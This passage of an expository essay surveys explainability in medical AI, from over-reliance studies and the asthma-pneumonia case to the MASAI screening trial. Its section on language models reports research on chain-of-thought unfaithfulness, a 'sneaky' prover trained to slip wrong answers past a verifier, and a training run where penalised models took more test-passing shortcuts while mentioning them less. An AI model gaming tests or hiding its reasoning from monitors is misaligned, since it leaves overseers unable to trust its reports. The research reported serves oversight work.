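Explanations can also make people more confident in an answer without making them more often right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either a heat map or text, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed after they saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

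*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) describes a "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations lead people to trust a system even when its advice is wrong. People may then accept outputs they would have questioned using their own judgment, a problem known as over-reliance or automation bias.

Boris Babic and colleagues made a related case against requiring explanations in a 2021 paper in *Science*. According to Health Exec's summary, *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they call what users gain from a post hoc explanation "ersatz understanding" because it gives them a false impression that they understand the black box better. They also object that explanations can be unstable. Changing a few pixels of an image may produce a different explanation, which would give a doctor good reason to doubt the system. They doubt that explanations make anyone more accountable,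 because a medical device may contain several black boxes and an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each.

The puzzle experiment supports the first objection, since participants' confidence rose while their accuracy did not. But the objections apply to explanations added to a black box, and Babic and colleagues accept interpretable models for some purposes. They would use one to decide which kidney patients get dialysis when a hospital has too few machines, even if the model were somewhat less accurate, because the procedure should be fair. Their critique is therefore a reason not to make post hoc explanations compulsory, but it does not show that a doctor gains nothing from understanding how a model works.

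### When explanations do help people catch errors

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI, ChatGPT-5, was right 60% of the time, and gave each of 80 people one of four kinds of help. The study reports both of the quantities in the joint-accuracy formula other than the model's accuracy.

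| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers overridden (*w*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 45.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 31.7% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 10.8% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people who saw the AI's own explanations did better than the AI alone. They caught more errors than the group that saw just the answer, but still missed over half. About two thirds of their 24-point advantage came from accepting more of the correct answers.

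The task probably accounts for much of this success. Readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself and may notice a false step, but a heat map contains no argument to check. In a separate experiment, 100 people worked on the visual puzzles. Those who read the AI's written explanations caught 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though this difference could be due to chance. The LSAT result may not carry over to accurate medical systems either. If a model were right 92% of the time, the same *w* and *c* would give a joint accuracy of 86%, lower than the model alone, although people would probably override such a model less often.

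Seeing a bad reason can also prompt people to rethink their own answer. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025), members of the public interpreted radiology reports with AI help. When both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved their judgment towards the correct answer.

People may also need to learn when to trust a system, which is hard if nobody tells them whether it was right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, comparing each human–AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. When people saw explanations but weren't told the correct answers, the pair did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations. When they were also told the correct answer after each case, the pair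 did better by 0.30, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no gain.

This would explain many of the poor results, since only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback and the typical study ended after about 30 cases. But the evidence is indirect, because none of the studies assigned feedback at random and those that gave it may differ in other ways. In medicine and lending, feedback is often slow or missing. A radiologist may not hear of a missed tumour until years later, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Hospitals could still collect confirmed diagnoses and show them to the doctors who used the system.

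### Flaws that developers can find by inspection

Developers have more time than a doctor with a patient waiting, so explanations may serve them better. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a network from Mount Sinai hospital that identified high-risk patients from their X-rays very well but performed far worse at other hospitals. The network had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its intensive care patients, not signs of disease. Rudin notes that it was picking up the word "portable" in the images, which identifies the type of equipment.

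Tests on Mount Sinai's own images could not expose this flaw, because the type of machine did predict which patients there were at high risk. Explanation methods can expose it by showing developers that the network relies on a label in the corner of the image. Amann and colleagues add that finding such errors before clinical validation saves time and money. Tests at other hospitals also revealed a problem, but a low score alone would not have shown the developers what to fix. Interpretable models make some flaws visible without a separate explanation method. For example, doctors noticed that a model of pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as lower risk.

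Inspection works only if someone can recognise what the model is using. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, cite a study in which AI models detected patients' race from X-rays, which trained professionals could not do. The models still succeeded after the researchers accounted for obvious clues such as body build and tissue density. If a diagnostic model used race in this way, a heat map might highlight an ordinary-looking patch of lung and raise no suspicion. Developers would be more likely to find the problem by comparing error rates between groups of patients.

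### What doctors can learn from a transparent system

The joint-accuracy formula covers one decision at a time, so it leaves out anything a doctor learns for later cases. Lim and colleagues base their argument for transparency on this kind of learning. They use "critical engagement" to mean that a doctor examines why a system made a recommendation, considers how those reasons bear on her own view, and decides whether to change that view.

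Lim and colleagues imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while the system recommends another. She sees that the system gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. Deferring to an accurate black box would have led her to the same choice, but she would not have learned about the risk, which she can now look for in other patients. With a black box, she must either keep to her own judgment, knowing that the system is more often right, or follow the system without knowing where she went wrong. Lim and colleagues think she loses some of her integrity if she follows it, because she acts on a conclusion that is not her own.

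Transparency can also help when a system's output matches a clinician's judgment. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is in danger without being able to say why. If the system highlights the patient's breathing pattern, she can watch for that sign in future and teach others to do the same. Researchers can learn this way too. In a case Lim and colleagues cite, a model for predicting the outcome of cardiac arrest gave unexpected weight to creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to check kidney function. This led researchers to develop a new score for choosing which patients should receive a form of resuscitation that circulates blood through a machine.

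One objection is that the system's real reasons may be useless to a doctor. Lim and colleagues discuss a hypothetical system that recommends palliative care partly because the patient plays badminton. They reply that badminton may be a sign of an active way of life, which the doctor could then discuss with the patient. This reply is weak on its own, since badminton might equally reflect an accident of the training data, and a doctor who is good at finding sensible interpretations will find one either way. More convincingly, they argue that developers should make the relevance of each reason clear and hospitals should train doctors to question it. They interpret the trial by Jabbour and colleagues as support for such training, but the trial did not test whether training works.

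Another objection is that doctors need good reasons for a recommendation, whether or not the system used them, and that a second AI could supply these reasons. Lim and colleagues compare such an AI to a gifted speaker whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions, including the bad ones. A patient would learn little from the speaker, because the defence would sound just as convincing when the decision was wrong. Lim and colleagues therefore count a post hoc explanation as transparent only if it closely matches how the model works. They leave open whether anyone can produce such explanations for the most accurate black boxes.

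Lim and colleagues claim only that critical engagement is one reason to prefer transparent systems, and that greater accuracy may outweigh it. Critical engagement matters less in emergencies, when stopping to examine a system's reasons may delay treatment. Their evidence that such engagement improves care consists mainly of examples. A direct test would train one group of doctors with a transparent system and another with a black box, then compare how well each group diagnoses new patients without any AI. Work by Berger and colleagues suggests that both groups should also learn the true diagnoses, since otherwise the first group might pick up the system's mistakes along with its insights.

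## Language models whose written reasoning is not a full explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers have found that this text often leaves out something that changed the answer. A doctor who asks a model about a patient with chest pain can get a diagnosis, an argument for it and answers to follow-up questions, but may still not learn everything that led to the diagnosis. If the written reasoning fully reported how the model reached its answer, some of the most capable AI systems would also be among the easiest to understand, and they might avoid the conflict between beneficence and explicability.

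### How the reasoning and the answer are connected

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. For each new token, the model passes the text so far through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every possible next token. That text includes what the model has already written, so in a long multiplication it can write down an intermediate result and use it several lines later, as a person would on paper. Written reasoning can therefore help produce the answer, unlike a post hoc explanation, which is produced after the answer.

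But a model's answer need not depend on its written reasoning. The computation in its layers may already make one answer more likely before it writes any reasoning, and the reasoning may then merely lead up to that answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises two early warnings from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that models can write justifications for answers that came from superficial cues in the question. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or put errors into it, and found that models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests that the altered steps had not mattered.

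A model's written reasoning can be clear without accurately showing how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) from coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed). Both differ from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. For example, a model might recommend refusing a loan and cite the applicant's low income when the applicant's name made the difference. The explanation is legible and the income really is low, but the model would have recommended approving the loan for someone with the same income and a different name.

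Readers need to know whether a model relied on its written reasoning when they cannot check the steps themselves, or when they want to know how the model will treat other people, as an auditor looking for bias in loan decisions would. A reader who can check every step, as people could with the law school admission questions that Cohen and colleagues used, does not need to know this.

### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

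Nobody can yet read off a large model's full reasoning and compare it with the text, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

faithfulness = (switches where the reasoning mentions the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted option)

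If a hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of those cases, faithfulness is 25%. Some answers change by chance when a model gets the same question twice, so a careful test corrects for this.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the best-known results. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with six kinds of hint about the answer, including a remark that a professor favoured one option and an answer placed in the question's metadata. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of the cases where the model had used it, and in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so lack of space does not explain the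 omissions.

Later work shows that how often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logical puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. In tests on eleven models, Dhoot confirmed an earlier finding that models readily follow simple hints, even incorrect ones, but write out their reasoning when a hint requires real computation. Written reasoning may therefore be most reliable for long calculations and least reliable for the simple cues that often worry auditors, such as a patient's age or an applicant's postcode.

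A model may behave differently when nobody has planted a hint in the question, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might be asked whether one river is longer than another, and then whether it is shorter. If it answers yes both times and supports each answer with a different argument, the arguments cannot both be the reasons for its answers. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more faithful on such tests, though not entirely.

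These tests are better at detecting unfaithful reasoning than at confirming faithful reasoning. A model's written reasoning may include every planted hint and still omit an untested cue that affected the answer. It may also give the wrong impression of how much the cues it includes affected the answer.

### What legibility costs in accuracy

Developers can train a model to write reasoning that people find easier to check, but this may make its answers less accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, gave an early measurement of this trade-off at OpenAI, using school mathematics problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow. To counter this, they trained three kinds of model in repeated rounds:

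1. A small "verifier" learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, which gives the verifier harder errors to learn from in the next round.

The verifier is much weaker than the provers, so a solution has to be simple enough for it to judge. As training progressed, people working under time pressure became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. This shows that a wrong answer can also be written clearly and persuasively. The helpful prover also got better at solving the problems, but training for correctness alone gave higher accuracy.

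Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how much checking improves and how much harm a wrong answer does. In an illustrative case, Model A solves 900 of 1,000 problems, and a user who checks its solutions accepts 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The user ends up with 810 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Model B writes more legibly but solves only 840. The user still accepts 90% of its correct solutions but only 20% of its wrong ones, and ends up with 756 right answers and 32 wrong ones. Model B leaves the user with 54 fewer right answers and 18 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is plausible for a drug dose but not for a crossword.

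School mathematics suits this method well because every problem has a known answer that the verifier can learn from. The experiment also tested whether people could check a solution, not whether the solution faithfully recorded how the model found it.

### Better models need to write less

Written reasoning also becomes harder to keep legible as models improve. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues examine monitorability, the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. They indirectly measure how well written reasoning serves this purpose by testing how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. A higher score on either test suggests that the written reasoning will be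 less informative.

Ability to reason without writing improved with better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers measure this by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the *i*-th token of a real text, and *N* is the number of tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity, and models with certain changes in architecture, could do more without written reasoning. Later training by trial and reward, and training on text from other models, could increase control over the reasoning.

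Better pretraining makes a model more useful but also reduces its need to write out its reasoning, which is a new form of the conflict between beneficence and explicability. Dhoot's results suggest that this matters because, if models reliably write out their reasoning only when they need to, each improvement in what they can do without writing leaves fewer problems on which the text is informative. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, but acknowledges that both measures are imperfect. However, a model that could answer without writing may still write a faithful account of its reasoning.

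Recent models fit the prediction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence of the link between perplexity and monitorability and urges every leading lab to publish its own figures.

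Training can push in the other direction. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, so a developer may be able to buy some intelligibility with extra computing time. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that training on problems with checkable answers can make reasoning more informative early on, but that this depends strongly on the training data, including how diverse they are. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information:

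*I*(reasoning; output) = *H*(output) − *H*(output | reasoning)

*H* stands for uncertainty, so the formula measures how much reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models without this problem. However, a reader can sometimes predict an output from reasoning that does not explain it. For example, a text that only announced the refusal of a loan would score well on this measure without showing how the applicant's name had influenced the decision.

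### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

A training accident at Google illustrates the danger of an obvious remedy, penalising a model whenever its reasoning shows something undesirable. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

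Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

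Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was hidden from view and the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not hold for larger runs. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding only a model's final answer can still change its written reasoning, because the same parts of the model usually produce both. If training makes answers look good to human raters, it may also make the reasoning look better than it is. A hospital that wanted its diagnostic assistant to give tidy, reassuring reasons could therefore make those reasons less useful as evidence of how the assistant works.

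### How far a model's internals can explain one answer

Researchers can also look inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. A neuron in a language model computes a single number, its activation, and passes it on. Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that they gave up too soon. He estimates that when each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job.

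Experiments published in November support part of his case. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output. One neuron makes the same contribution in two unrelated topics, adding the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

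Knowing what each neuron does is still far from explaining an answer. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92% of activations and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, but this left 320 active neurons per layer for each token. In a model with 40 layers, that would be 12,800 active neurons for one token and 6.4 million activations for a 500-token reply. The problem may grow with scale, since inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

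The connections between neurons are also hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied strong connections that seem to serve a purpose but are irrelevant or even harmful to what the model does. Because of these, a researcher who understands every part may still misread how the parts work together. This may help explain why experts' estimates of progress differ so much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

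For a single answer, researchers can identify some of the concepts a model used and switch off neurons to test whether they mattered. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out intermediate concepts, though they present the results as preliminary. Such methods might reveal that a patient's race influenced a diagnosis when the written reasoning did not mention it, but they cannot yet give a doctor a complete account of why a model preferred one diagnosis to another. Two leading research teams have also moved away from seeking complete accounts. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team would turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems, and Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic.

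### Results that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can often do without an explanation of how a model reached its result. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each with up to three ways to satisfy it, can all be met at once. Under the hypothesis, there is some constant *c* greater than zero for which no method can solve every case with *n* yes-or-no variables in fewer than about 2^(*cn*) steps. The refutation gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for every such *c* it beats this bound once *n* is large enough.

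The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from definitions, axioms or earlier steps, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails. People still have to trust the checking program, which is the same for every proof, and confirm that the final statement and its definitions express the intended claim. These are usually far shorter than the proof. People do not have to trust the model, and the proof would still be valid even if the model's written reasoning were entirely unfaithful.

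Mathematicians still want to understand why a result is true. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They could look for a clearer argument after they knew the claim was correct, without having to give up the result.

A diagnosis cannot be checked this way, because it is a claim about a particular patient and does not follow from axioms. A cough, a fever and a shadow on an X-ray are compatible with pneumonia, but also with heart failure or cancer. A computer can verify that a dose is right for a patient's weight, but confirming that the patient has the disease the drug treats requires evidence from a biopsy, the response to treatment or the course of the illness. That evidence may come too late to help the patient, or never come if the patient recovers for some other reason. Researchers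 can measure how often a system is right on past cases, as Microsoft did with its diagnostic system, but a success rate does not establish whether the next diagnosis is correct.

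## The argument for relying on tested results instead of explanations

Doctors often cannot confirm a system's diagnosis when they receive it, but they can find out how often the system has been right about similar patients. In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that in medicine such a record is a better reason to trust a system than an explanation of how it works. If he is right, a hospital that has to choose between beneficence and intelligibility should usually choose beneficence.

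### London's argument

London starts from the reason people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will stand, because engineers understand the materials, the loads and the site well enough to calculate what will happen. In that field a good explanation is strong evidence of a safe bridge. London argues that medicine is rarely in this position, and his argument has five steps:

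1. An explanation supports a decision only if the theory behind it is true and reasonably complete.
2. Medical theory is often neither. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.
3. A plausible theory can sustain a harmful treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this belief was false.
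4. Careful testing can establish whether a treatment works even when nobody knows why.
5. Trust in a medical decision should therefore depend mainly on tests of its results, whether a person or a machine makes it.

Drug development gives him further evidence for the second and third steps. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than the control group.

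London concludes that preferring a less accurate model puts patients at risk, since some will have diseases that go undetected and others will have unnecessary tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless someone can give concrete assurance that patients will gain something else that makes up for the risk. Where a simple model is as accurate as a complex one, as is often the case with tables of data, this risk does not arise. Where the simple model is less accurate, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard try to identify a compensating gain by arguing that doctors make better use of systems they understand, but experiments on explanations have so far given this argument only weak support.

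London wants more evidence than a good score on past cases. He wants regulators to approve each system for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. He also wants developers to test it on several datasets that reflect different settings and look for conditions in which it becomes inaccurate. In his view, a trial should compare the system with usual care on outcomes that matter to patients before hospitals adopt it, and hospitals should keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

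Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, object that AI differs from the drugs in London's examples because it can stand in for the doctor who decides which patients should take a drug. They add that doctors accept drugs with unknown mechanisms because drug testing is so well established, and AI has no comparable testing yet. The lack of established testing is a reason to build better tests, which London also wants. The objection about standing in for doctors is harder to answer. The philosopher Berman Chan also rejects the comparison with lithium, because of what doctors owe their patients.

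### The pneumonia case

Both sides of this debate use the same example, a mid-1990s project to predict deaths from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains that the project was meant to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, their AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On another, they led by only about 0.02.

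The researchers also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble early and get to a doctor sooner. A hospital that followed the model might have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

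The researchers saw the asthma pattern in the rules and inferred that the neural network had learned it from the same data, though accounts of this case, including London's, often attribute the pattern to the network. The researchers knew ways to correct the network for asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low risk for the same reason. They chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them correct it by changing a single number.

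Two decades later, Caruana and his colleagues returned to the second dataset, which covers 14,199 patients. They fitted an additive model with ten interactions between pairs of facts. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model's graphs showed the asthma pattern and similar ones for chest pain and chronic lung disease. Caruana also mentions one for heart disease. The team had not known of these other patterns in the 1990s, because the rule-based model had not learned them.

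Caruana recommends using a model that people can inspect and correct. An expert can look at the graph for asthma and flatten it, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. He advises against deleting the asthma column from the data. He does not explain why in detail, but a model without that column might learn a similar pattern from related facts, such as wheezing.

London replies that the model was not wrong about the question its data could answer. Hospital records allow a model to estimate

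*P*(death | the patient's facts, usual care)

but the decision about whom to admit depends on

*P*(death | the patient's facts, treatment at home)

Suppose the first figure is 5% for asthmatic patients and the second is 20%. A model that predicts 5% is accurate, and a hospital could use it to find patients who do badly under usual care and may need more. The model becomes dangerous only when someone uses the 5% to decide who can go home. London therefore wants developers to work out which decision the data can support, validate the model for that decision and prevent its use for others. He also warns that people who see a plausible association in a readable model may mistake it for a cause and act on it.

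Caruana agrees with much of this. He points out that the asthma pattern would make an insurer's forecasts of deaths more accurate, so whether a model is correct depends on its use. The two still disagree about how to find out whether a model suits its use. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients came from the same records and had received the same care. To test the admission decision itself, a hospital would have had to send asthmatic patients home on the model's recommendation and record how many died.

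London could answer that someone should have asked before any such trial whether the recorded outcomes depended on treatment, which requires knowledge of the data but not of the model. But the researchers noticed the problem with asthma only when they read the rule, and the problem with chest pain only when they saw the graph. Inspecting the model did not show them how to fix it, though. An expert who redraws the asthma graph is guessing at the second probability, and the corrected model still needs testing.

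The case is also a poor example today of giving up accuracy for transparency. In the 1990s, using logistic regression meant losing a good deal of accuracy on one of the two datasets. The newer additive model is also transparent, and the researchers lost no accuracy with it on the dataset where they tried it.

### Trust in a reliable process

London's position needs an account of why a good record justifies belief in the next result. In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma offered one that they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people are justified in believing what they see in good light, even if they know nothing about how eyes work. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can likewise be justified in believing an opaque AI system's output if there is good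 evidence that the system is reliable.

They name four kinds of evidence. Verification and validation check that the software does what its designers intended and that its results match known cases. Robustness analysis tests whether small changes in the inputs or assumptions alter the results. The other two are the record of success and failure of similar systems and the judgement of experts who know the field and the methods. For a system that reads mammograms, the evidence might include its error rate on past scans, its results on images from different machines, the history of earlier screening software and radiologists' review of its mistakes. None of this requires anyone to understand how the system arrived at its score for a particular scan.

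Durán and Jongsma's view demands more than trust in a single accuracy figure. But it still faces an old problem for reliabilism, that of deciding which process has to be reliable. Suppose that a system is right about 95% of all patients but only 60% of those who are over 80 and have had a lung removed. A doctor treating someone in the smaller group needs the second figure but may not know that it exists. Every patient belongs to countless groups, and a doctor who cannot see which facts affect the output has little guidance on which group's error rate to look up. Intelligibility can therefore help people decide what to test, even if testing is what finally justifies trust.

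Durán and Jongsma also hold that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. A doctor may have good reason to believe a prediction that a patient will die within a year, but still has to consider with the patient whether to continue treatment.

### Whether machines face a stricter standard than doctors

London also compares AI systems with doctors. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age, sex and other illnesses often goes beyond what any trial has established, relying on associations built up through experience. Neither the doctor nor anyone else may be able to say which associations produced the decision, or whether another doctor would have made the same one. In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues made a similar point about human decisions in general, noting how much people rely on intuitions they cannot put into words. The reasons people give afterwards may not be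 the ones that led to their decisions.

If explicability is a principle that applies to every medical decision, doctors violate it all the time, which few of its defenders want to accept. If it applies only to machines, its defenders need to justify holding machines to a different standard from doctors.

The philosopher Uwe Peters denies that people and machines are equally opaque. A doctor's quick judgement may come from norms that she learned consciously in training and later absorbed, so it can be based on reasons that she cannot list. Others can look for those reasons in medical teaching, professional guidelines and the habits of her hospital. An AI system learns from data that people selected and labelled, but nothing ensures that it absorbs the same norms.

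Peters's reply works better for typical decisions than for suspicious ones. A guideline can explain why most doctors order a scan after a head injury, but not why one doctor departs from it by ordering fewer scans for poor patients. Investigators would have to compare that doctor's decisions across many patients, much as they would test an opaque model.

Another response is to defend the double standard, as Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh did in 2021 for certain situations. One reason to hold AI to a stricter standard is that a flaw in widely sold software can affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, while a doctor's strange habit harms only that doctor's patients. Another is that doctors share a basic understanding of the world that rules out some mistakes, such as judging a patient's illness by the type of X-ray machine.

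But machines are much easier to test. A developer can run a model on 100,000 past cases, or change one patient's recorded race and see whether the output changes, and nobody can do that with a doctor. London argues in favour of computers that their reliability is easier to measure and improve. This suggests that hospitals can reasonably demand more evidence about a machine's results than about a doctor's, but not that the extra evidence has to be an explanation.

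### Benefit in a trial and in a simulation

London's position depends on someone producing evidence of benefit. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening comes close to what he asks for. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The marks showed radiologists where to look but not how the system had calculated the score.

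The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than others.

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
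| Specificity (share of women without cancer cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to count AI support as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out a rate of interval cancers more than 20% higher. AI support met this standard. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and the rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases".

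The benefits are clearer for detection and workload. Lund University reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, which matters because breast radiologists are in short supply. According to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, the developers had trained, validated and tested the system on more than 200,000 scans before the trial.

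The rise in sensitivity needs some care. Sensitivity is

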